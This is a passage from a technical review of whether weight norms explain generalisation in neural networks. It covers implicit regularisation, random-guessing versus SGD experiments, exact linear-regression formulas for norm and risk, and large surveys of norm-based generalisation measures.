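Suppose gradient flow always found a solution that minimised some function R of the weights. R would then have to take the same minimum value at all four endpoints. Rotating and rescaling the data extends this argument to every non-zero weight vector, so R must be constant and doesn't favour any solution. Rank doesn't distinguish between the solutions either, because every non-zero weight vector has rank one.

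The practical difference is tiny, though. When γ = 5, the weights end with a norm of 5.103, compared with a minimum of 5.099. More generally, gradient flow on one ReLU neuron never moves further from any exact solution, so by the triangle inequality a run that starts at zero and fits the data ends with at most twice the smallest possible norm. Standard norm-based bounds on test error tolerate a factor of two. This example therefore rules out an exact description of implicit regularisation by norms, but a theory of generalisation may need only an approximate one.

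### Finding networks by random guessing

A more radical view is that the optimiser hardly matters. According to the volume hypothesis, the weight settings that generalise well take up far more volume than the other settings that fit the training data. Almost any method that fits the data would then generalise.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares the probability that SGD ends at a particular function with the probability that random weights compute that function, given that they fit the training data. The two were closely correlated across several standard networks and datasets, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. The paper concludes that SGD is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias". Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this work relies on an approximation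 that requires infinitely wide networks.

Random networks can also be expected to generalise for a theoretical reason. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) considers data labelled by a small "teacher" network and a larger network whose weights take only a finite number of values. A huge number of weight settings make the larger network compute the teacher's function, because once some weights switch off the extra neurons, most of the other weights can take any value.

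Suppose each weight has 16 possible values and the network computes the teacher's function whenever 100 particular weights are right. The share of all settings that compute it is then at least 16^(−100), or about e^(−277). A setting with a test error of 10% or more fits 10,000 random training examples with probability at most 0.9^10,000, or about e^(−1,054). On average, therefore, the good settings outnumber the bad ones that fit the data by a factor of at least e^776, however many weights the network has in total.

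Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the argument to continuous weights, drawn uniformly between −M and M from those that fit the data. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the labels, a random network of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about

wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. M enters only through a logarithm, so networks with very large weights can still generalise. A version of the bound also allows for some corrupted labels. But the bound needs a lot of data. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, it is useful only if n is well above 300,000. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that nobody could train a network this way.

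### Does gradient descent add anything?

In *Loss landscapes are all you need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested random guessing on very small problems by drawing random weights until they found networks that fit a few training images. At matched normalised loss, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues therefore argued that the architecture matters most and SGD has only a secondary effect.

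Peleg and Hein argue that this comparison put SGD at a disadvantage by drawing its initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large give large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network fits the data, and training nearly stops. They tested this with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, trained on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random guessing. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Random guessing did about as well as before, because rescaling a layer doesn't change a ReLU network's predictions. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guessing, it improved almost all of them, even though they already fit every training image.

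They then varied the size of the networks. Extra width helped SGD but made little difference to guessing. Extra depth made guessing worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, while the effect of depth comes from the architecture. The results partly support both sides, since guessing did much better than the 50% expected by chance and SGD did better still. But the datasets are very small. A random labelling fits 16 examples from two classes once in 65,536 tries, and each further example doubles the number of tries, so no one can run this comparison on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

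In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit by returning to matrix factorisation. They prove that as the factors get wider, random guessing becomes no better than ignoring the training data. The entries of a wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so the known entries contain no information about the missing ones. They also prove that gradient descent works well in some of the same cases. But if the true matrix has rank one, guessing becomes almost perfect as depth increases, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one.

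The theorem about width doesn't contradict the counting argument, because it excludes ReLU. It covers linear networks and some with other non-linear functions, such as tanh. The theorem about depth applies only to linear networks, where depth alone can create a preference for low rank, without gradient descent.

### Three explanations for the correlation

If test error depends on rank rather than norm, a large norm could be a result of high rank. A matrix with ten nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, has ten times the nuclear norm of a matrix with only one. Norm and test error would then rise together as long as the singular values stayed similar in size. The correlation could fail or reverse where low rank requires a few very large singular values, as in Razin and Cohen's example.

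On the random-sampling view, a large norm could instead be a sign of a complicated function, one that few weight settings compute. Pretraining on corrupted labels might lead SGD to such a function, which would raise both the norm and the test error.

A third possibility is that the norm reflects the difficulty of the data. Random labels require a more complicated function than true ones, however the network is trained. This could explain why Neyshabur and colleagues found larger norms as they added randomly labelled images, but it can't explain the main experiments by Liao and colleagues, in which every network ended up fitting the same correct labels.

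Peleg and Hein's results also support the earlier suspicion that, when Liao and colleagues varied the initial weights, the larger norms were only a by-product of how the networks learned. In Peleg and Hein's small networks, large initial weights hurt SGD but not random guessing, so the size of the weights was harmless in itself. If the same is true of larger networks, the correlation between norm and test error in Liao and colleagues' experiment comes from training dynamics rather than capacity.

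### Replies in defence of norms

Defenders of norms can reply that the right norm depends on how the weights enter the function. In the earlier regression example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gradient descent from zero found (1, 2), which has the smallest ordinary norm. If we instead set w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ from tiny equal values, gradient flow approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values (2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2)). Gunasekar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* also describes work on linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, in which the quantity that training minimises shifts between the sum of absolute values and the ordinary norm as the initial scale changes. Norms describe the bias exactly in these cases, but only for a given architecture and starting point.

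Another reply is to measure the function instead of the weights. The Barron norm of a function is, roughly, the smallest total weight with which a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width can compute it. The function 4 · max(0, x) has Barron norm 4, however one scales the weights of a network that computes it. Madhow and Wang use this norm in one of their bounds, which applies to a random network that fits the data. If the true function has Barron norm Q and p inputs, the network's mean squared error is at most about Q²(W/n)^((p+3)/(2p+3)), ignoring logarithms. A norm can therefore determine how much data is needed even when the learning method doesn't use norms. But this is the norm of the function to be learned, and the bound doesn't require the trained network's weights to be small.

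However, Razin and Cohen's example also counts against function norms, because the product matrix is the function that the network computes, and every norm of it goes to infinity. A defender has to argue that such cases are unusual, or limit the claim to problems such as classification with cross-entropy, where the maximum-margin theorems apply. Peleg and Hein's experiments give this narrower claim some support. As they widened their networks, SGD found solutions with much larger margins relative to the network's estimated sensitivity to its input, and test accuracy rose. With random guessing, these margins grew only slightly and test accuracy stayed about the same.

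## What linear models show exactly about norm and test error

In linear regression, both the norm and the error on new data have exact formulas. A larger norm can go with a larger or a smaller error, depending on why the norm is larger.

### The two formulas

Suppose that each of n training examples has a vector x of d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and that d is greater than n + 1. The label is β · x plus noise with variance s², where β is the true weight vector and r² is its squared length. The model is the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly, which is where gradient descent ends if it starts from zero.

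The excess risk, or risk for short, is the average squared error on new examples, excluding the unpredictable noise in their labels. Because the features are independent and have variance 1, the risk equals the squared distance between the model's weights and β.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, so that the labels are y = Xβ + ε. The smallest solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = Πβ + u.

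Here Π = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects a vector onto the span of the training inputs, and u = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε is the extra weight needed to fit the noise. The learned weights are therefore the part of β that lies in that span, plus u.

The training inputs span n of the d dimensions, in random directions, so Πβ keeps on average n/d of the squared length of β. The squared length of u averages s² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from one input to the span of the others. That squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and its reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1). The noise has mean zero, so the cross term averages out, and

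expected squared norm = r² n/d + s² n/(d − n − 1).

The model's error is the missing part of β, minus u. These two vectors are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

expected risk = r² (1 − n/d) + s² n/(d − n − 1).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove the risk formula this way in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), and the same steps give the norm formula. We call r² n/d the captured signal and s² n/(d − n − 1) the fitted noise. Captured signal raises the squared norm and lowers the risk by the same amount, while fitted noise raises both. The table gives the values for n = 100, r² = 1 and s² = 0.25.

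| Features | Captured signal | Fitted noise | Squared norm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.83 | 1.32 | 2.15 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1. The fitted model does worse with 120 features because it fits so much noise, and only slightly better with 1,000 features because it captures so little signal.

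### Why one model has a larger norm than another

More noise raises the squared norm and the risk equally. In the model with 200 features, doubling the noise variance to 0.5 raises both from about 0.75 to about 1.

Without noise, adding data raises the norm and lowers the risk. The squared norm is then r² n/d and the risk is r² (1 − n/d), so they add up to r². With 200 features, going from 50 to 150 examples raises the squared norm from 0.25 to 0.75 and lowers the risk from 0.75 to 0.25. The norm grows because the model has learned more of β. Nagarajan and Kolter also found norms growing while test error fell in deep networks. If s² is 0.25, the risk falls only up to about 99 examples. From there until n gets close to d, each extra example adds more error by fitting noise than it removes by capturing signal. At 150 examples the squared norm is 1.52 and the risk is 1.02.

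As the number of features grows from 120 to 200, the squared norm and the risk both fall. Above about 202 features, the norm keeps falling but the risk rises. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that the norm falls because a model with more features can spread the weight needed to fit the same labels over more of them. The risk rises because the training inputs span a smaller and smaller share of the space that contains β. If the noise variance is at least as large as r², norm and risk fall together however many features there are, but the model is always worse than predicting zero.

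For large n and d, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, express the risk directly in terms of the squared norm N:

risk = √((N − (r² − s²))² + 4r²s²) − s².

The risk falls as the norm grows until N = r² − s², which is 0.75 in the example, and then rises.

Suppose gradient descent starts from a random vector of squared length a² instead of from zero. Training leaves the part perpendicular to the inputs unchanged, and this part adds a²(1 − n/d) on average to both the squared norm and the risk. With d = 200 features and n = 100 examples, initial weights of squared length 1 add 0.5 to each. These linear models all fit the same correct labels perfectly, but those with larger norms do worse because they retain more of their random initial weights. This resembles the experiment in which Liao and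 colleagues varied the initial weights of image networks.

These results also depend on fitting the noise exactly, which ridge regression avoids by adding a penalty λ‖w‖². For independent features the best penalty is λ = d s²/r², and Wang and colleagues show that the risk is then r² − N. At this penalty the remaining error is, on average, perpendicular to the estimate, so their squared lengths add up to r². If only the number of examples varies, the model with the larger norm always has the lower risk, even with noisy labels.

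### When the features change but the target does not

People usually plot test error against the number of weights. The error often peaks when a model has barely enough weights to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. Wang and colleagues asked what happens to this pattern when error is plotted against the norm instead.

They studied random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random first layer that stays fixed while the output weights are trained. With more features than examples, the risk of the minimum-norm solution rises linearly with its squared norm. With fewer features than examples, the risk follows a U-shaped curve as the norm grows. Plotting risk against norm shows no separate second descent, because adding features beyond the peak reduces the norm again. Simulations with 100 training examples closely followed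 the predicted curves. At equal norm, the model with more features than examples had the lower risk.

This differs from the first table, in which risk rose while the norm fell from 0.75 to 0.13. Adding features in that table also changes the true function, because it spreads the same total signal r² over more features. In a random-feature model, the true function stays the same, and extra features only help the model approximate it.

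Belkin and colleagues analyse a simple case of this kind. The target depends on a fixed pool of d features, but the model uses only k of them, chosen at random. The signal in the unused features acts as extra noise, so the effective noise variance is r²(1 − k/d) + s². When k is greater than n + 1, the formulas become

expected squared norm = r² n/d + (r²(1 − k/d) + s²) · n/(k − n − 1),

expected risk = r²(1 − n/d) + (r²(1 − k/d) + s²) · n/(k − n − 1).

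The captured signal no longer depends on k. A larger model has access to more of the signal, k/d of it, but recovers a smaller share of what it has access to, n/k, and the two changes cancel. Only the fitted noise varies, so the risk always exceeds the squared norm by r²(1 − 2n/d). With a pool of 1,000 features, 100 examples, r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the difference is 0.8:

| Features used | Squared norm | Risk |
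|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6.05 | 6.85 |
| 200 | 1.16 | 1.96 |
| 500 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

The last row of each table is the same model. It has the lowest risk in this table, but in the first table it has the highest risk of the models with at least 150 features.

The same calculation shows why the larger model has lower risk at equal norm. When a model has k features, fewer than the n examples, its risk exceeds its squared norm by r²(1 − 2k/d). This gap is wider than the larger model's because k is less than n. At a squared norm of 1.27, a model with 50 features has a risk of 2.17, while one with about 191 features has a risk of about 2.07.

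Hastie and colleagues describe another case where extra features help. Each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. For natural choices of the settings, the risk keeps falling as features are added beyond the number of examples, and the largest model has the lowest risk. They note that this matches the behaviour of neural networks better than the isotropic example does.

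In Wang and colleagues' models, the slope of the line depends on the number of examples and on how much the features vary in different directions. If the variances follow a power law, the slope gets smaller as the training set grows. The same norm can therefore go with a high risk at one sample size and a much lower risk at another.

### Noisy labels in kernel machines

Label noise is the simplest shared cause of high norm and high test error, but it can affect one much more than the other. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) studied this in kernel machines in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. A kernel machine makes a prediction by measuring how similar a new input is to each training input, multiplying each similarity by a coefficient, and adding up the results. This amounts to linear regression on a fixed and often infinite set of features, so it again has an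 exact minimum-norm solution.

One synthetic dataset had 50 input coordinates and two classes that were easy to separate along the first. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, but test error stayed close to the lowest that any classifier could reach with such labels. With 10% noise, it was still only slightly above the lowest possible. When the classes overlapped from the start, extra noise hardly changed the norm. Real data showed a similar contrast. Adding 1% noise raised the norm considerably on MNIST, whose labels are nearly all clear, but even 10% made little difference on TIMIT, a speech dataset whose classes are much harder to tell apart.

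The risk added by an erroneous weight is the squared weight multiplied by the variance of the input in that direction. In the isotropic case, where all features have variance 1, each unit of squared weight used to fit noise adds one unit of risk. But an erroneous weight of 10 on a feature with variance 0.0001 adds 100 to the squared norm and only 0.01 to the risk. A smooth kernel has many such low-variance features, so it can fit a few wrong labels with a large increase in norm and a small loss of accuracy.

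Belkin and colleagues also prove that noise forces the norm to grow with the data. For a Gaussian kernel, any classifier that fits every noisy label, with at least a fixed margin on a constant share of them, has a norm above

A e^(B n^(1/D)),

where D is the number of input coordinates and A and B are constants. This eventually exceeds any power of n, whereas the usual bounds on test error contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n. Such bounds must therefore diverge even if the classifier stays accurate. The word "eventually" matters, though. With 50 coordinates, n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 between a thousand and a million examples, so the theorem alone says little about datasets of ordinary size. Their measured norms did grow quickly with the number of examples.

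When researchers added random labels to a network's training data, both norm and test error rose. Noise can produce the same correlation in a linear model, where every step can be worked out exactly. But a tenfold increase in norm may come with a large loss of accuracy or almost none, depending on which weights the model uses to fit the noise.

### A peak in the norm without a peak in the risk

In the simplest linear models, the fitted noise grows without limit near n = d, so the norm peaks and causes the risk to peak. But a peak in one does not always mean a peak in the other. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2023) gives a counterexample.

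In their model, each input contains a signal along one fixed direction plus random noise in every coordinate, and the target depends only on the signal. They fit the data with a ridge penalty μ²‖w‖², using 1,000 examples and varying the number of features. With μ = 0.1, the risk peaks while there are still fewer features than examples. That peak is gone with μ = 0.2 or 0.5, but the norm still peaks at larger penalties. Under a technical condition on μ, they prove that the norm peaks where the ratio of features to examples equals 1/(1 + μ²).

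Risk has two parts: variance, which comes from the random noise in the training sample, and bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over that noise. In the counterexample, the variance still rises and then falls as the number of features grows, but most of the risk is bias, so the peak in variance is not visible in the total risk.

### Which norms keep growing with more data

The examples so far use the ordinary weight norm and models that minimise it. Zhang and Louis (2025) study other norms in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*. The ℓ_q norm raises the absolute value of each weight to the power q, adds up the results and takes the q-th root. It is the ordinary weight norm when q = 2 and the sum of the weights' absolute values when q = 1.

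They consider models that fit the data with the smallest possible ℓ_p norm, where p is above 1 and at most 2. A small p favours solutions with a few large weights. They then measure each solution with other norms, for q between 1 and p. Early on, the many features that don't affect the label dominate the solution. Once the training set is large enough, the features that do affect it take over, and a simple rule determines what each norm does next. If q is greater than 2(p − 1), the norm levels off. Otherwise it grows in proportion to

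n^(1/q − 1/(2(p − 1))),

which is constant when q is exactly 2(p − 1).

For p = 1.9 the threshold is 1.8, so the solution's ℓ_1.85 norm levels off while its ℓ_1 norm keeps growing as n^0.44. Whether more data appears to make the solution larger therefore depends on which norm one measures.

The sample size at which the change happens also varies. Zhang and Louis ran experiments with 50,000 features, only one of which affected the label. For p = 1.5, the change came at about 1,400 examples. It came later with 50 relevant features. For p = 1.9, it did not come within the range they tested, and the norms kept growing roughly as √n. The exact formula for p = 2 gives the same growth rate, since the squared norm is approximately (r² + s²)n/d when n is much smaller than d.

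Test error didn't consistently rise or fall as the norm grew, either. With 5,000 relevant features and p = 1.1, test error first rose and then fell as examples were added, while the ℓ_1.1 norm rose throughout.

Zhang and Louis found similar patterns in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, where the scale of the initial weights plays the role of p. The learning rate also mattered when the labels were noisy. In one such setting, the ℓ_1.1 norm grew across the whole range of sample sizes at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.001 it rose and then approached a plateau. Without noise, the learning rate made almost no difference. The theorem covers only linear regression with independent Gaussian features, squared loss and exact fitting, and the match with diagonal networks is empirical.

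### From linear models to deep networks

Linear models connect directly to neural networks in one setting, when a network is so wide that training barely moves its weights. Its output is then approximately a linear function of the change in those weights, and Hastie and colleagues point out that gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the data. The norm in the linear formulas therefore corresponds to the distance from the initial weights, rather than to the norm of the trained weights. Hastie and colleagues also prove that the risk approaches the same limit for certain random non-linear features as for Gaussian ones.

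In the isotropic model, very large models end up no better than predicting zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading too much into that model, because deep networks can learn features and exploit structure in their inputs. Linear regression also has no hidden layers to move scale between, so the question of which norm to use barely arises in its simplest form.

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks with squared loss on 4,000 MNIST images, with 20% of the labels corrupted, and varied the number of hidden neurons. Test loss showed the usual double descent as the networks got wider. When they plotted it against the path norm instead, it formed a U-shape for small networks and an almost straight rising line for large ones, much like in the random-feature model. The pattern was similar with 10% and 30% of the labels corrupted.

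The pattern disappeared with other measures. The sum of squared weights and the spectral complexity from Bartlett and colleagues' bound both kept rising with width, so the widest networks had the largest norms even though their test loss had fallen again. Much of the increase in the sum of squares probably comes from initialisation. Under the standard rule that Wang and colleagues used, the initial weights of a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs have an expected squared norm of about 200 with 100 hidden neurons and about 900 with 1,000. Subtracting the initial weights helped only partly. The squared distance from initialisation fell slightly once the networks were wide enough to fit the data, but eventually seemed to rise again.

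## Whether the correlation holds across many trained networks

Most of the experiments above changed one thing at a time, such as the share of corrupted labels or the scale of the initial weights. Networks in ordinary use also differ in depth, optimiser, learning rate and other settings. Several groups have therefore trained many networks with varied settings and checked whether those with larger norms had higher test error.

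Whether the correlation holds depends on which settings vary. It is usually positive among networks that share an architecture with normalisation layers and differ in learning rate, batch size or weight decay. It mostly disappears when researchers pool networks with and without normalisation layers. When depth or dropout varies, networks with a larger product of norms tend to have lower test error.

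Most of these surveys measure the generalisation gap in error. Some of the most recent evidence for a positive correlation is based on the gap in loss, which also rises when a network is more confident in its wrong answers.

### A survey of 2,187 networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the survey that later ones build on. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations.

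Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could have predicted much of the gap between training and test error. Nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99%, so this gap was close to the test error. All the networks used batch normalisation, which Jiang and colleagues merged into the neighbouring weights before measuring any norm.

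They scored more than 40 measures with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks two at a time. A pair agrees if the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs).

The share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0 is no better than guessing and a τ of 0.5 means three in four pairs agree.

A single hyperparameter can dominate this score. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which detected a network's depth perfectly, but was otherwise random, would have a τ of 0.362 in their collection. They therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, averaged the results for each hyperparameter, and then averaged those seven averages. The depth measure scores only 0.11 by this method.

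The table gives their results for four norms. The spectral bound is similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues with the reference matrices set to zero.

| What varies | Weight norm | Product of Frobenius norms | Spectral bound | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.24 | 0.44 | −0.26 | 0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.52 | −0.20 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.67 | 0.05 |
| Depth | 0.33 | −0.91 | −0.91 | 0.93 |
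| Optimiser | 0.19 | 0.32 | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Weight decay | 0.12 | 0.73 | −0.07 | 0.34 |
| Width | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Average of the seven | 0.052 | 0.117 | −0.434 | 0.311 |
| All pairs of networks | 0.073 | −0.297 | −0.537 | 0.373 |

Across all pairs of networks, the weight norm orders them barely better than guessing. The spectral bound orders only about 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would be more accurate. The path norm orders about 69% correctly.

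The product of Frobenius norms is the closest measure to the one Liao and colleagues used. It correlates positively with the gap when batch size, learning rate, optimiser or weight decay varies. This is good evidence for their pattern, because it concerns errors rather than confidence and nobody pretrained these networks on corrupted labels. But the correlation is negative over all pairs.

### How depth and dropout reverse the correlation

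Depth is the main reason for the negative correlation. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 layers (two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers, plus a final layer). If every layer had a norm of 2, the product of the norms would be 128, about 8,200 or about 34 million, respectively. The deeper networks usually had the smaller gap, so any measure that multiplies the layers' norms ranks the networks in the wrong order.

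Jiang and colleagues also scored a version of the product that adjusts for depth. The adjustment leaves the correlations for the other six hyperparameters unchanged, but it changes the correlation for depth from −0.91 to 0.91 and the correlation over all pairs from −0.30 to 0.42. The sign of the correlation across networks of different depths therefore depends on how one adjusts for the number of layers.

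Depth also inflates the path norm's score. Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing a norm helps predict which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Once the depths of both networks were known, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.03 for the path norm and from 0.22 to 0.08 for the spectral bound. The path norm does more than track depth, since its correlation with the gap is positive for every hyperparameter, though close to zero for learning rate.

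Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one neuron. In this survey, more dropout nearly always reduced the gap but tended to increase the norms. Jiang and colleagues call this unexpected, because a larger norm should mean more capacity and therefore more overfitting.

Other measurements by Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout raises the weight norm by lengthening training and improves performance by a different route. Networks with more dropout needed more steps to reach a given training loss, and their weights ended up further from where they started. Removing some neurons at each step makes the training data harder to fit, which would give the weights longer to grow. The reversal for the weight norm also seems to develop late in training. When the researchers stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the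 norm's correlation for dropout was −0.01 rather than −0.52.

Distance from the initial weights correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, at −0.26 over all pairs and −0.72 when only the learning rate varied. Higher learning rates moved the weights further and usually gave smaller gaps. The negative correlation remained among networks trained without weight decay.

Five repetitions on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same results. In a further run on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the weight norm's correlation over all pairs was 0.37, much higher than on CIFAR-10. Depth again accounted for most of this correlation, and the average over the seven hyperparameters was only 0.12. The survey covers only small convolutional networks trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), so it doesn't settle how norms behave in larger models.

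### Failures that averages hide

A measure can have a high average τ and still be completely wrong in some settings. If it orders every pair of networks correctly in nine settings and every pair incorrectly in the tenth, its average τ is 0.8. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst setting, because a correct theory would not fail there.

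They applied this standard to 24 measures, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks differed in width, depth, learning rate and training set size, and they used each measure to predict which of two networks had the larger gap between training and test error. Every measure was always wrong for at least one change of setting, so none was better than a coin flip in the worst case.

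This is a demanding test, since a single bad setting is enough to fail it. Dziugaite and colleagues start from this result and examine each hyperparameter separately. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. Most measures performed well when the size of the training set changed, unlike the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter found to grow with more data. All the measures had trouble with changes in width and depth.

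Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a norm can predict error without causing it. They use the support vector machine, which picks the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. With n training examples and inputs of length at most ρ, the error is at most about ρ‖w‖/n, ignoring logarithms. The norm is informative here because the training rule ties it to the distance between the data and the decision boundary. Rescaling w after training would break this link, since it changes the bound but not the predictions.

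Among deep networks trained in one way, the weight norm may reliably predict test error, but it may stop doing so when the training method changes. One way to test this is to change the method slightly and compare how much the norm and the test error each change.

### Large changes in the norm with little change in error

Zhang and Louis ran this test with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They trained it on between 100 and 50,000 images, changing only the optimiser or the learning rate. Test error barely changed, but the path norm changed enormously.

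With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training set and fell steadily as the set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Dividing by the margin didn't remove these differences.

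The path norm also changed differently during training depending on the optimiser. With SGD, the network fitted all its training data by about epoch 27, and the path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network didn't fit all the data until about epoch 114, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. Comparing the two networks at different times could therefore lead to different conclusions about which had the simpler solution.

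Even the link between norms and corrupted labels, one of the best-supported findings in earlier experiments, depended on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with Adam on 10,000 FashionMNIST images grouped into two classes, and corrupted a varying share of the labels. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the direction in which the path norm moved as corruption increased.

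These results are compatible with the earlier surveys. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, the path norm had its weakest correlations for learning rate and optimiser, the two settings that Zhang and Louis changed. Dziugaite and colleagues report that norms successfully predict the effect of the learning rate, but their test checks only whether the norm and the gap move in the same direction. A norm can pass it while greatly exaggerating the size of the change.

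### Two training runs with the same predictions

Zhang and Louis inflate the weights of a network with normalisation layers using the training schedule mentioned earlier, which relies on matching two runs. One run uses a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay, and the other uses an exponentially increasing learning rate and a weight decay that changes over time.

The simplest case needs no weight decay at all in the second run. If multiplying the weights by c leaves the loss L unchanged, then differentiating L(cw) = L(w) gives

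∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

Larger weights therefore have smaller gradients, and a larger learning rate can compensate. Suppose the ordinary run has learning rate η and weight decay λ, so that

w_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ) w_t − η ∇L(w_t).

Let a = 1/(1 − ηλ). The second run starts from the same weights, with no weight decay and a learning rate of a^(2t+1) η at step t. If its weights at that step are a^t w_t, then its next weights are

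a^t w_t − a^(2t+1) η ∇L(w_t)/a^t = a^(t+1) [(1 − ηλ) w_t − η ∇L(w_t)] = a^(t+1) w_{t+1}.

The second run's weights therefore always point in the same direction as those of the ordinary run, and both networks make the same predictions.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the second run's weights are about 148 times as large as the ordinary run's after 100,000 steps. In a five-layer network, the product of the layers' norms is about 72 billion times as large. The weights can grow even faster if the weight decay also varies.

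Nobody would normally train a network this way, since the learning rate in this example grows 22,000-fold. The construction doesn't rule out a correlation among ordinary runs, but in such a network any correlation must come from something else that varies with the norm.

Zhang and Louis prefer measures of the function to measures of the weights. They favour a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, which is close to the random-sampling view of generalisation. This bound increased from MNIST to FashionMNIST to CIFAR-10, as did the test error. It ignores the optimiser by construction, so it can't explain any performance differences the optimiser causes.

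### Networks with and without normalisation layers

The most favourable recent results for the weight norm come from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. They trained about 50 networks for each of 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per combination. They measured the generalisation gap as a difference in loss.

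For eight of these combinations, the table shows how often the network with the smaller weight norm had the larger gap. Guessing would give 50%. R² is for a straight-line fit of the gap to the weight norm. The ViT is a transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the others are convolutional networks trained with SGD.

| Architecture and dataset | Wrong pairs, with normalisation | R² | Wrong pairs, without normalisation | R² |
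|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 0.68 | 36.4% | 0.20 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 0.65 | 46.7% | 0.42 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 11.2% | 0.70 | 41.9% | 0.00 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 0.77 | 54.0% | 0.01 |

A larger weight norm clearly goes with a larger gap in loss in networks with normalisation layers, but the relationship is weak or absent in networks without them. If the norm measured capacity, one would expect the opposite, because normalisation layers remove most of the norm's direct effect on the output.

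Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the layers' scales balanced, which makes the norm less ambiguous. That can't be the whole explanation, because the norm did poorly for the convolutional networks without normalisation, where they also used SGD and varied the weight decay, and did well for the normalised transformer, where they didn't use SGD. A more likely reason is that in normalised networks the norm mainly reflects the learning rate and weight decay, which also affect performance in other ways.

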